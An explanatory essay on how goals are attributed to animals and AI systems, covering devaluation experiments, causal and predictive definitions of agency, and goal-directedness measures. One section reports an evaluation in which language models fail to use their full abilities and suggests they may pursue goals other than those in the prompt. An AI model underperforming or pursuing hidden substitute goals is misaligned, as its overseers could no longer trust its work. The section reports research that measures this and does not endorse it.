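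Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain, in a fixed order, for sugar solution. After the sugar was paired once with illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. They performed the first less often only if they had tasted the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues concluded that learned signals for food partly influence the action closest to the reward, whereas the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned from tasting the food. If a rat performs the last action before eating less often once the food is devalued, that is therefore weaker evidence of a goal than the same change in an earlier action.

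### How practice makes a habit

In 1982 Adams tested whether longer training turns an action into a habit. Rats earned either 100 or 500 food rewards, one for each lever press, and then half of each group learned to dislike the food. In a test where pressing produced no food, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others after 100 rewards, but not after 500. Nelson notes that when pressing produced food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less however long they had trained. The rats with more training did dislike the food, but their dislike had not affected their pressing in the test without food.

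Repetition alone did not explain this. Other rats pressed about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Those that did so over two days remained sensitive to devaluation, while those that took ten days did not. In another experiment, some rats earned only 100 rewards by pressing but received hundreds more for free while the lever was out of reach. They also became insensitive, which suggests that exposure to the reward matters as well as practice.

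The effect of practice also appears when the experimenter changes what the action does. Dickinson, Squire and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for rewards, then introduced a sugar solution that arrived at random times but was delayed if the rat pressed one of the levers. Rats that had earned 120 rewards per lever in training learned to avoid the lever that delayed the sugar, while those that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

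How the experimenter pays for the presses matters too. On a *ratio schedule*, the reward depends on the number of presses. If B is the rate of pressing, Y the rate of reward and n the chance that a press pays, then

Y = nB.

If n is 0.1, raising the rate from 10 presses a minute to 20 raises the reward from one pellet a minute to two. On an *interval schedule*, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. If that takes a minute on average, pressing 20 times a minute earns hardly more than pressing 10 times. Perez and Dickinson describe experiments that matched the two schedules on either reward per press or reward per minute. Either way, only the rats on ratio schedules were sensitive to devaluation. They propose that rats learn what pressing does by noticing that more pressing brings more food. On this theory, a rat that presses at the same steady rate every day stops getting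 this evidence.

But rats seem to keep their knowledge of what the lever produces even while a habit controls their behaviour. Nelson describes a study by Coutureau and Killcross, who temporarily inactivated part of the frontal cortex in rats that had trained for a long time, and found that their pressing became sensitive to the value of the food again. Rats may also not form a habit at all. Colwill and Rescorla found that when rats had several actions and foods, an action remained sensitive to the value of its food despite long training.

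The evidence in humans is weaker. In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported that after several days of practice, people went on pressing a button for a snack they no longer wanted. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments, including attempts to repeat the 2009 study, in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. People certainly have habits, but a few days of pressing buttons in a laboratory may be too little to form one, or people may notice they are being tested and think about what they are doing.

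### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether young chicks could learn that approaching food drove it away. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup they already knew. A motor moved the cup whenever the chick moved. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so walking 10 centimetres towards the cup widened the gap by 10 centimetres, and walking 10 centimetres away narrowed it by the same amount. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

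Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks succeeded in 99% of trials if the cup moved alone and 94% if the walls they could see moved with it. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, they succeeded in 35% and 22% of trials, respectively. In most failed trials, the chick chased the cup away. Once Hershberger turned the motor off, every group reached the cup in at least 96% of trials, so weakness and lack of hunger do not explain the failures.

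One chick did find a way to get the food. It walked sideways, looking at a piece of shiny tape above the cup instead of at the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was straight in front of it. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too early and saw the cup, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

Hershberger took the results as support for the theory that animals are feedback systems. On this view, a chick selects what it wants to see closer up, and its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. Reversing the feedback makes the legs increase that difference instead. According to Heyes and Dickinson, approach fails the belief criterion in this experiment, since an animal that approached food because it believed that approaching worked should stop when approaching no longer worked.

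Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that approaching did sometimes seem to work, and that a success rate of about 30% might be enough to maintain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a pigeon on an omission schedule. The pigeon pecked at a light that had signalled food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the light no longer signalled food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then began to follow the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. A belief that pecking causes food would not explain this pattern, because the pigeon started pecking again each time not pecking had brought the food back.

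This explains the pigeon well, but the chicks might have wanted the food and been unable to learn that their only way of getting it no longer worked. Their failure on the belief criterion is therefore evidence that a belief about consequences didn't control their approach, but it is weaker evidence about whether they had a desire.

### Why the kind of memory matters

Heyes and Dickinson's criterion can be applied to machines as well as animals. Suppose a program can press a lever for sugar or pull a chain for grain, and that each food is worth 1 to it. A learner that stores only *action values* keeps one number for each action and adjusts it after every reward:

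Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward it has just received and α is the learning rate. After long training, Q(lever) and Q(chain) are both close to 1. Away from the lever, the program then discovers that sugar is worth nothing. Neither number changes, because it has no record that the lever produces sugar. If α is 0.1 and no food arrives during the test, repeated presses reduce Q(lever) from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, but repeated pulls reduce Q(chain) by the same amounts. The program has no reason to prefer the chain, and it fails.

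A learner that stores consequences keeps the probability of each outcome apart from its value, and combines them when it chooses:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o),

where the sum covers every outcome o, and u(o) is the outcome's current value. This program has recorded that the lever produces sugar and the chain produces grain. When u(sugar) falls to 0, V(lever) falls to 0 while V(chain) remains 1, and the program pulls the chain on its first attempt.

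Contingency degradation separates these programs less clearly than devaluation does. If the first program also stores a value for waiting, free food gradually raises that value until pressing is no longer worth the effort. The program then passes the test without ever recording which food the lever produces. Devaluation is the stricter test because it gives the program no time to learn anything new about the action.

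Some methods store more than action values but less than a full model. The best known is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each action, it records how often each later state is likely to follow, usually giving less weight to states further in the future. Multiplying each of these figures by the state's current value and adding the results gives the value of the action, so this learner would also stop pressing the lever as soon as sugar lost its value.

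The successor learner does worse when the route to a reward changes. Suppose that going left leads to a red room with sugar, going right leads to a blue room with grain, and only sugar has value. The experimenter swaps the foods and places the learner directly in each room so that it can learn what is there now. A planner that stores each step separately can work out that going right now leads to sugar. The successor learner has corrected its records for the rooms, but it has not gone left since the swap, so its record for going left still predicts sugar. It therefore goes left and finds grain.

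This learner still seems to have a goal, since it was looking for the sugar and was mistaken about where to find it. People make similar mistakes. In 2017 Momennejad, Russek and colleagues found that participants adjusted better to a change in rewards than to a change in routes. Passing a simple devaluation test is good evidence that a system has stored what its actions lead to, but testing whether it works through the steps requires a change of route.

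### A causal definition of an agent

The rat experiments rely on the experimenter knowing what the animal wants, which is hard to know for a program or a dish of neurons. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

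Unlike a measure of how well a goal predicts what a system actually does, this definition depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

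0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore choose right, and should switch to left if the cheese is usually there. It should also switch if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, because choosing right would then give it only a 0.30 chance. Like Hershberger's chicks, it would then have to set off away from the food to reach it.

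The procedure for finding an agent has five steps:

1. Choose the variables. Here they are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on the others. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its policy.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, such as the chance of slipping, while holding the other mechanisms fixed. Give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and see whether its policy changes.
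3. Find out whether each variable matters to the mouse in itself, by cutting off that variable's later effects. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means.
4. Cut off the effects of the choice. If the mouse ends up in a random square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. If its policy still changes with the cheese, something other than the effects of its choices must be responsible.
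5. Classify a variable as a decision if its policy adapts because of its effects, and as part of the goal if the policy responds to it for its own sake.

The second step covers both rat tests. Changing the value of reaching the cheese is a form of devaluation, and changing how the mouse's choice affects its position alters the contingency. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change and never switch policies without a reason, and the experimenter must be able to alter each mechanism freely. The procedure could therefore miss the goal of a mouse that learned badly.

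The definition is in one respect easier to satisfy than the devaluation test. A program that stores only action values can adapt after enough trials, so it may count as an agent even though it would fail the test Adams and Dickinson gave rats. But the definition excludes the ordinary thermostat, which passes the tests of feedback and persistence. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat turns the cooler on when the room is cold and makes the room colder.

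### Intended outcomes and side effects

An agent's action usually has many effects, and only some of them are reasons the agent took it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an effect as intended if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to have that effect too.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were certain to receive the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would do so. The definition also covers the steps towards a goal. A robot that needs coffee beans to make coffee intends to get them, because it would skip that step if someone else were certain to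 supply them.

People often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving to charity because she wants to help, wants to look generous and wants the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Keeping her money would be worth only 4 if she still got one of the benefits, but 8 if she got two. Any two benefits are therefore enough to make keeping the money at least as good as giving. The definition counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that is sufficient in this way but would not be if any member were removed. Alice therefore intends all three benefits, since each belongs to such a pair. She also receives the charity's newsletter but does not care about it, and it is not intended because no such set includes it.

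A further condition excludes outcomes that happen by luck. A spy who uses a false signal to send submarines into a minefield intends the result. If the signal never arrives and a submarine chooses the same course at random, the spy has not intentionally caused the result. The definition also depends on what the agent believes. If a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he did not intend to kill him that way.

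In Pong, the definition can distinguish following the ball from trying to hit it. Suppose the ball were certain to bounce back wherever the paddle was. A player that moved only to return the ball would then have no reason to move, but the one-rule player would still follow the ball.

A player could also keep moving because it had not noticed the change. Ward and colleagues therefore give one definition based on what the agent believes and wants and another based only on its behaviour. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent if the agent adapts optimally to changes and does so only to gain utility.

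### Reversing the paddle

In Pong, the experimenter can reverse the controls so that the command "up" moves the paddle down and vice versa. The picture, the ball and the scoring stay the same.

The one-rule player does what Hershberger's chicks did. When the ball is above the paddle, the player sends the command "up", the paddle moves down, and the gap grows. The paddle soon reaches the bottom of the screen and stays there as long as the ball is higher. The player hits the ball only if the ball happens to arrive there, and it doesn't improve with practice.

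A slow learner starts as badly but improves if it keeps learning. Suppose it stores the chance of a hit for each command, separately for balls above and below the paddle. With the ball above, its stored values are 1 for "up" and 0.2 for "down". Each miss after the reversal reduces the value for "up" by a tenth of its current value. After 16 misses the value is about 0.19, and the learner switches to "down". Its values for balls below the paddle haven't changed, so it needs another series of misses to correct that response. A large network might take far longer. Neuwirth and Riley's network took about 6,000 rounds to learn the normal controls from scratch.

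A planner with a model of the game needs to correct only its belief about how the commands move the paddle. It may move the wrong way once or twice, notice that the paddle is not where it expected, and then use the opposite command whether the ball is above or below the paddle. If someone tells it about the reversal in advance and it can use that information, it need not make any mistakes. Correct play in a situation the system has not met since the reversal is much better evidence of planning than eventual recovery.

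But an engineer could also make the one-rule player recover quickly just by adding a line that swaps its commands whenever the gap between paddle and ball has grown for three moves in a row. The program would then adapt within a second and would probably count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Its goal, though, would be to keep the paddle level with the ball, since its commands would not depend on hits or points.

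To find out whether a player is trying to score, the experimenter also has to change the value of the outcome. For example, the experimenter could deduct a point for every hit and tell the player before it plays again. A planner that wants points should start avoiding the ball at once. The program with the extra line would keep following the ball, and the slow learner would follow it until it had lost enough points. A planner that simply liked hitting the ball would also keep following it, so this test distinguishes between goals as well as between ways of pursuing them.

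### Whose adaptation counts

The thermostat fails the causal test because it does not change when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat a trained reinforcement-learning policy the same way. Training would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but a policy that no longer learns generally will not adapt. They stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

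This reasonably explains why thermostats suit their purpose. But it makes the answer depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary, and almost any useful object becomes part of an agent if that boundary includes the people who made it. For example, a hammer would have a different shape if nails worked differently, but the goal belongs to the toolmaker, and attributing it to the hammer would be misleading.

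Evolution raises the same problem without a designer. In a world where food retreated from anything that approached it, chicks that walked the other way would leave more descendants, and after many generations most chicks might do so. But Hershberger's chicks would still have starved. Heyes and Dickinson argue that the rationality that matters is that of the individual's own psychological processes, not that of evolution. Because evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, behaviour that involves no belief or desire can look rational there, so they think the decisive tests have to use unusual conditions.

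Retraining falls between redesign and an animal's own learning. If a Pong program automatically updates its weights after every game, the updating is as much part of the program as learning is part of a rat. If engineers instead collect new games and retrain the program, its adaptation depends on their noticing that it is losing and wanting to fix it. A claim that a system has a goal should therefore state what the system includes and how much time it has to adapt.

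A network with frozen weights can also adapt if its internal activity carries information from one moment to the next and training has taught it to use that information. Suppose someone trains a network with a memory on thousands of versions of Pong, some with reversed controls, and then freezes the weights. In a new game, the network may issue "up", detect that the paddle moved down, and reverse its commands from then on. Large language models likewise respond to new information in a conversation while their weights stay the same.

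Whether such a network has changed its policy depends on what the policy takes as its input. If the input is everything that has happened in the session, the policy was fixed from the start and included what to do if the controls were reversed. If the input is only the current picture, the policy changed when the network detected the reversal. Similarly, a rule that took a rat's entire history as input could describe all the rat's learning without changing, and on that reading the rat would not be an agent. To avoid this, Kenton and colleagues' account of the mouse treats each trial as a separate game and lets the mouse change its policy between trials. By the same standard, a network that changes its play from one rally to the next can be an agent within a session, even though its weights stay the same.

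This network may have learned only to recognise whether the controls are normal or reversed, and to switch between two fixed ways of playing. An experimenter could test how much it can adapt by introducing a change that was not in its training, such as delaying the effect of each command, or making "up" work normally in the top half of the screen and backwards in the bottom half.

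## Attributing goals by how well they predict behaviour

Changing an outcome's value or an action's effects can reveal why a system acts, but only if an experimenter can make those changes. Another approach is to observe the system and attribute a goal to it if assuming that goal predicts its behaviour better than other assumptions do. The observer is then justified in making the attribution.

### The intentional stance

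The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its makers intended, so she can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

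Assuming that a chess program wants to win helps an opponent predict its moves. In a typical position the program has many legal moves, but only half a dozen or so are any good, and the opponent can ignore the rest without knowing anything about the program's code. Dennett concludes that if attributing beliefs and desires to something predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, it really does have them.

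The strategy also works on a thermostat, which turns the boiler off once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett considers this the simplest case worth discussing. The thermostat could have only about half a dozen such beliefs, and they are barely about heat, since the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water level in a tank. He imagines giving it a camera to spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating, and makes it more natural to say that its beliefs are about heat.

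Accurate prediction is not enough to attribute goals to a system, since even a stone on the ground would qualify. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay. But everybody already knew that it would, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to match what it does. He excludes the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power.

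The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical process covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The goal of getting food unites these cases. In a thermostat, one mechanism already covers everything the goal would explain, so the goal is redundant. By this standard, the one-rule Pong player has no goal either.

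### Whether a useful pattern is real

If a system's goals are whatever helps an observer predict its behaviour, they may seem to be a convenient fiction. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict all human behaviour from the movements of particles. They would no more need to attribute goals to people than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. It would then seem that people have goals only from the point of view of less capable observers.

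Dennett replies that the Martians, by calculating only movements, would miss what different movements have in common. A stockbroker, for example, can order 500 shares in General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with much the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works when they do is an objective fact.

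*Real Patterns* (1991) makes this reply more exact. Dennett considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, and no shorter description exists if the dots are completely random. But if the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

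Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. An observer could predict the program's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good player would do. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, which also offers a system of patterns, but not one that anybody has got rich by betting on.

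The compression argument answers the charge that goals are fictions, but it allows rival descriptions of a system's goals to be equally real. Two observers might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, make different mistakes, and predict her behaviour equally well over the long run. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them is right.

### Agents and devices

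The lectern shows that a goal has to predict better than the alternatives. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device directly by its input-output mapping, and an agent by a goal together with the assumption that it usually chooses the best action for reaching it. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, then

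P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In the general version, shorter descriptions count for more.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. The thermostat is close to a tie, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The one-rule Pong player is similar. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would need a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. On this criterion, a system that only reacts to the current position can still be an agent.

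Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device followed a fixed rule that set each move based on the last move and whatever was directly ahead, and there are about 280 trillion such rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the path was hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device explanation than under the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the path was about 900 times more probable under the agent explanation. The agent explanation also predicted the path better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device would have been unlikely to get there.

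The result depends on which agents the observer considers. One path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation won when every agent had to keep a single goal throughout, but the agent explanation won by a larger margin once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. They also classed a wall-following triangle as a device, but their list of goals contained only balloons, not goals like "stay close to a wall".

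The result also depends on the observer's computing power. With unlimited time, an observer could describe any agent as a device by adding one general program that works out the best action for a goal. That program has a fixed length, so the agent description could be shorter than the device description by at most that length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest counting computing time as well as length, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

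### Measuring prediction in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal-based prediction with a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability. They express the goal as a *utility function*, a number assigned to each outcome that is higher for outcomes the supposed agent prefers. For a single choice among n actions, their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

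MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n)],

where

π_β(a | s) = exp(βU(a, s)) / Σ exp(βU(a′, s)).

U(a, s) is the average utility of taking action a in situation s, and the sum in the second line covers every available action a′. E is the average over what the system does. β stands for competence. When β is 0, the model picks actions at random, and as β rises, it picks the best action more reliably. The measure uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour. "Maximum entropy" means the model is as random as it can be for its level of success, so it assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well the system pursues that goal.

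Suppose a mouse has to go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on. Getting it is worth 1 and missing it −1.

- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every choice with certainty. The score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit.
- If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which gives the correct side a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits.
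- If it chooses at random, the best β is 0, the model is the same as the uniform guess, and the score is 0.

The score falls steeply between the first mouse and the second because each mistake counts heavily against an observer who confidently expects the correct choice. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19 instead of 1 and 0.28 bits.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. Longer tasks can produce higher scores, since a mouse that makes ten such choices could score up to 10 bits. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because consistent avoidance is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score for avoidance negative when the two need to be told apart.

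An important limitation is that the measure compares predictions based on the goal with guessing, not with predictions made by treating the system as a device. A toy that used a light sensor to turn always towards yellow would also score 1 bit if the cheese were the only yellow thing in sight. A reliable thermostat would score highly on the goal of keeping the room near its setting, and a good chess program would score highly on the goal of winning. The one-rule Pong player would score well on keeping level with the ball but less well on hitting it, because many of its early movements don't affect whether it reaches the ball in time.

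The score also applies only to the situations in which someone measures it. For Neuwirth and Riley's network, "it wants to score points" might have predicted its moves in ordinary Pong quite well, but the network's play collapsed against an unfamiliar opponent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that, as in causal adaptation tests, measuring the score after changing the environment might separate real goals from ones that only fit the usual conditions.

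### Lack of ability and lack of pursuit

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not care much about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by asking how much of its ability a system uses in pursuing the goal it has received. Their measure is

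GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. A system with little ability can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The researchers estimated R* by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but measurements were typically off by 10% of a block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a builder that made the same errors as in the separate test and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random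 pairs average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder averages 16.8 and the model averages 16.2, the model's score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks:

- In the second, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- In the third, it also had to build them, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong at random and a 20% chance of receiving an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
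- The fourth combined everything, so the model had to measure, plan and build.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

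The scores depended on more than ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at following a building plan when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to devise the plan, so they received lower scores. The order of the models was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below its estimated ability.

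This is good evidence that the models could have done better, but it is less clear that they were not trying. Combining several steps may itself be an ability, which a model could lack while being good at each step. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan, and that the length of the text did not explain the drop in performance. But measuring carefully while thinking about towers may still be harder than measuring alone.

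The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring one block twenty times. A low score may therefore mean the model is pursuing a different goal.

### Five objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such measures fail in simple cases. Most of their objections concern maximum entropy goal-directedness, and some of its known properties provide a better reply to these objections than other properties do.

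If the maze contains no cheese, every route leaves the mouse without it, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the mouse would then count as directed towards anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores 0 for a utility it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. The measure is not too generous here, because the shared score of 0 means only that none of these behaviours provides evidence of the goal. It may be too strict, though, since a mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze may want cheese very much. To detect this, an observer would also need trials in which cheese was available.

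**The cheese-craving stone.** A stone in the mouse's place cannot move, so its best behaviour and its random behaviour are the same. The measure handles this case because, with only one possible action, the highest possible score is log₂ 1, which is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing proof may already cover the stone. They also suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach could help with such cases, but the stone's actual, random and best results are identical, so that approach's formula becomes 0 divided by 0 and gives no score.

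Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Every policy then earns the same utility, so the only goal-based prediction is a uniform guess and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proof about lack of influence covers this case, because the mouse's choices lead to different states, even though those states have the same utility. But the proof works by showing that every policy earns the same utility, which is also true here, so its conclusion holds however someone draws the causal diagram. The score could be above 0 if falling in from the left were worth more than falling in from the right, but that would be a different goal.

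**How finely to specify the goal.** The measure alone does not settle whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If an observer counts a system's own actions as its goal, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score.

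Their own experiment illustrates the difficulty. They calculated the best way for a simulated agent to cross a grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When the region covered four squares, the agent headed for the nearest ones. It scored 18.9 when measured against the goal of reaching the whole region, but about 35 against the best-fitting goal that a search algorithm could find. MacDermott and colleagues explain that its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching only the nearer squares, even though its reward covered all four.

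When two descriptions of a system's goal make different predictions in new trials, the measure shows how much better one predicts than the other. Suppose an experimenter puts cheddar on one side and Gouda on the other, swapping them at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheddar scores 1 bit for wanting cheddar and 0 bits for wanting cheese of any kind, because both sides have cheese and the second goal doesn't predict which one the mouse will choose.

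If two mice smell the same cheese and each chooses a direction in response to the other's choice, the causal diagram contains a loop, which the measure does not allow. Dividing time into short steps removes the loop, because each mouse can then react to the other's previous move. An observer could also treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the surroundings and score the first mouse as usual.

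Neither solution accounts for strategy. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have lost the scent, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, an observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that these calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The measure's known properties do not resolve this objection, which matters for any system that interacts with people or other agents.

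### What behaviour leaves open

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for systems that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world.

In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and it knows exactly how often each one works in ordinary patients and how the results vary with blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who are also taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Patients who naturally have that blood pressure may differ from others in hidden ways, so their results do not show what will happen when a drug produces it in everyone. Two models of the world can therefore agree about all the earlier patients and disagree about the new ones:

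| Patients | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI that wants its patients to recover chooses treatment B for ordinary patients under either model, so its earlier behaviour doesn't show which model it has. It chooses B for the new patients under model 1 and A under model 2.

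Bellot and colleagues also state exactly when an observer can rule out at least one choice. The requirement is easier to meet if the new condition was already common in the earlier data or if the observer has seen the system in several environments. If the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any choices.

These results assume that the observer knows the goal. A system might pursue an internal substitute, such as its own idea of health. Unless the observer assumes something about how the substitute relates to the measurable outcome, they can't use past behaviour to narrow down what the system will prefer in a new environment. If the substitute counts at least 90% of measurably healthy patients as healthy, the observer can set some limits on those preferences, but in the medical example the limits are too wide to rule out either treatment.

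Rajcic and Søgaard reject objective measurement because they think these scores describe only how well an observer's model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues, who devised one such score, partly agree. They describe it as the evidence of goals that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goals.

But a result that depends on choices need not be arbitrary. Once someone has specified the goal, the possible actions and the range of situations, anyone with the same data should get the same score. The mouse that always chose cheddar scores 0 for "any cheese", whatever the observer hoped to find. Rajcic and Søgaard are right if "objective" means independent of every modelling choice, but the measures are still objective in the sense that other people can check the results and use them to prove a hypothesis wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are open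 to using the measures as practical guides, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

The measures are most informative when those choices stay the same, such as when comparing two possible goals over the same trials, or one mouse before and after training. They are little help in judging whether a mouse is more goal-directed than a chess program, because the two face different numbers of choices. If cheese is the only yellow thing that either one meets, the measures also cannot distinguish the mouse from the toy that turns towards yellow. Telling those two apart requires changing the situation or looking inside the system, as Arghal and colleagues did when they combined behavioural tests with probes.

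## Whether the system represents its goal and its surroundings

Researchers often ask whether a system's internal states represent its surroundings or its goal. This is hard to tell because every physical system is full of causes and effects, and most of them represent nothing.

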